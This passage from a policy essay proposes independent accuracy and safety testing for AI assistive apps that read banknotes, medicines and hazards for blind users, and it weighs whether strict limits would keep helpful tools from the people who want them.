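The medicine limit is deliberately out of reach for most developers, few of whom can run 30,000 realistic attempts. A tool that can't show this accuracy should read out the printed text, say that it hasn't identified the medicine, and offer a check by a pharmacist or another dependable method. *From White Canes to Edge AI* similarly recommends that assistants built on VLMs say when an image is too dark or blurred for them to answer, and hand over to a person when they can't do a task reliably.

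Someone other than the developer should run the test, with blind and low-vision volunteers who bring their own phones. Each volunteer makes about ten attempts, with banknotes in random order and some of them worn. The tester scores attempts and sessions as in the physical trials. If ρ is 0.05, the banknote test needs about 435 volunteers. At $50 each, they would cost about $22,000 before staff costs, which is a lot for a small company. An association of blind people could spread the cost over several apps by having one panel try them all in the same session.

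The tester should report results separately for people with no sight, people with low vision, people with a hand tremor, and cheap phones. A full-size test of every group would be too expensive, but about 300 attempts without an error support an error rate below 1% for that group. That is a reasonable minimum, but the published results should state that it is weaker than the overall limit. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), which concerns smart glasses, also recommends separating results by users' needs and by the risk of the task. It recommends measuring time, effort, near misses and recovery from errors as well as completed tasks.

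In the attack stage, a tester gets a copy of the app, an AI agent and one week to make the app read a low-value note as a higher-value one. She starts with white-box attacks on a copy of the model, then tries simpler marks, such as glued numerals and pen strokes. She prints the 20 most promising marks on mock notes or authorised specimens, following the physical protocol described earlier. Volunteers then photograph these notes alongside notes with random marks.

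Luck will partly determine which of 20 marks appears worst. If every mark had a true success rate of 5% and volunteers tried each one 50 times, at least one mark would probably succeed six or more times, an apparent rate of at least 12%. The tester should therefore collect new attempts with the three worst marks. Each passes if it produces the chosen wrong value in none of 59 independent attempts, or in at most one of 93. Either result supports a true success rate below 5%.

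The developer should also publish robust accuracy on image files at attack budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. This measure shouldn't have a pass mark, because nobody knows how well it predicts errors on real banknotes. It is mainly useful for comparing versions. If an update lowers robust accuracy by more than five percentage points, the developer should repeat the physical attacks before releasing it.

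For stair and exit descriptions, volunteers photograph mock scenes, and the tester counts false alarms as well as missed hazards. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents for disabled users, points out that badly calibrated alerts are also a safety problem for people who rely on them. A user who hears a false warning every minute will soon ignore the true ones. The test has to cover the complete system, including its delays. *From White Canes to Edge AI* describes a comparison in which glasses guided people to an object using either local software or a cloud VLM. The local software was faster and gave fewer wrong directions.

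Warnings also arrive late if they can't interrupt other speech. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* reports this gap in major commercial systems. Someone walking at one metre per second covers five metres while her glasses finish a five-second description of a shop window. The acceptance test should therefore trigger a warning during a long answer and time how soon it is audible. The review itself, published in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, also proposes a framework that adapts to the task. Its findings are about missing features and don't show how often those gaps cause harm. Buyers should check which products the journal article covers, because an update can add a missing feature.

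A pass applies only to the version tested. The developer should repeat the test after any change to the model, the way the app prepares photos or the confidence threshold, and whenever a central bank issues a new note. For small changes, the developer can first run the old and new versions on 3,000 stored photos. An update that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would be obvious, because it would produce about 15 errors instead of three. A rise to 0.2% would produce about six, which could easily be chance. An independent tester should keep these photos, because a developer who sees them will eventually tune the app to them.

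Cloud assistants need more frequent checks. The tester should send them a fixed set of photos and questions every week and run the full test whenever the model version changes. As with banknote machines, a pass should expire after a year even if nobody has reported a change.

### Could strict limits take away useful tools?

Limits like these could keep imperfect but helpful tools from the people who want them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and thinks the July amendment mainly bought time. She is writing about the Act in general, but her argument is especially strong for assistive tools because their market is small and Envision is already about to stop development.

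Users also face risks without the tool, so its safety should be compared with that of their existing methods. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that in early tests, cane users hit significantly fewer obstacles with Mobilio, Harvard's navigation app, than with Google Maps. Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, gives the reduction as 41% indoors. A rule banning any navigation app whose users ever hit an obstacle would have banned Mobilio and left its users with more collisions. The tests were early and provide little evidence about rare, serious accidents, so they support comparing apps with users' existing methods more than they support releasing any particular app.

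The same comparison supports a strict limit for banknotes. If a user receives ten notes a day and one in 2,000 is not what the cashier says it is, she receives about two wrong notes a year. A banknote reader with a 1% error rate will catch nearly all of these, but it will also misread about 37 correct notes a year, so it will be right in only about one in 20 of its disagreements with cashiers. At an error rate of 0.1%, it will give about four false alarms a year and be right in a third of disagreements. The one in 2,000 figure is an assumption, and a second photo would settle many false alarms. Still, a user who has wrongly accused several cashiers will probably stop speaking up, and the reader will then no longer protect her from dishonest cashiers.

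A tool that fails the test should not have to leave the market. A developer can often meet the limit on wrong answers by raising the confidence threshold, and the limit on refusals stops her from raising it so far that the tool becomes useless. If she can't meet both limits, she could still offer the feature for sorting notes at home, where a mistake does little harm and the user can check again, while telling users not to rely on it for checking change. The pass mark would then apply to the claim that a tool is fit for checking cash from strangers.

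Publishing test results should be compulsory, even for uses where passing the test is not. An app could read them aloud during setup, for example "About one wrong answer in 200 banknotes, and one refusal in five photos." Some users will accept those rates for the sake of independence and others won't, but few now have the figures they need to decide. Where an error can kill, the tool should meet the limit or decline to answer, because a user who accepts a known risk of misreading a banknote has not agreed to the same risk with tablets.
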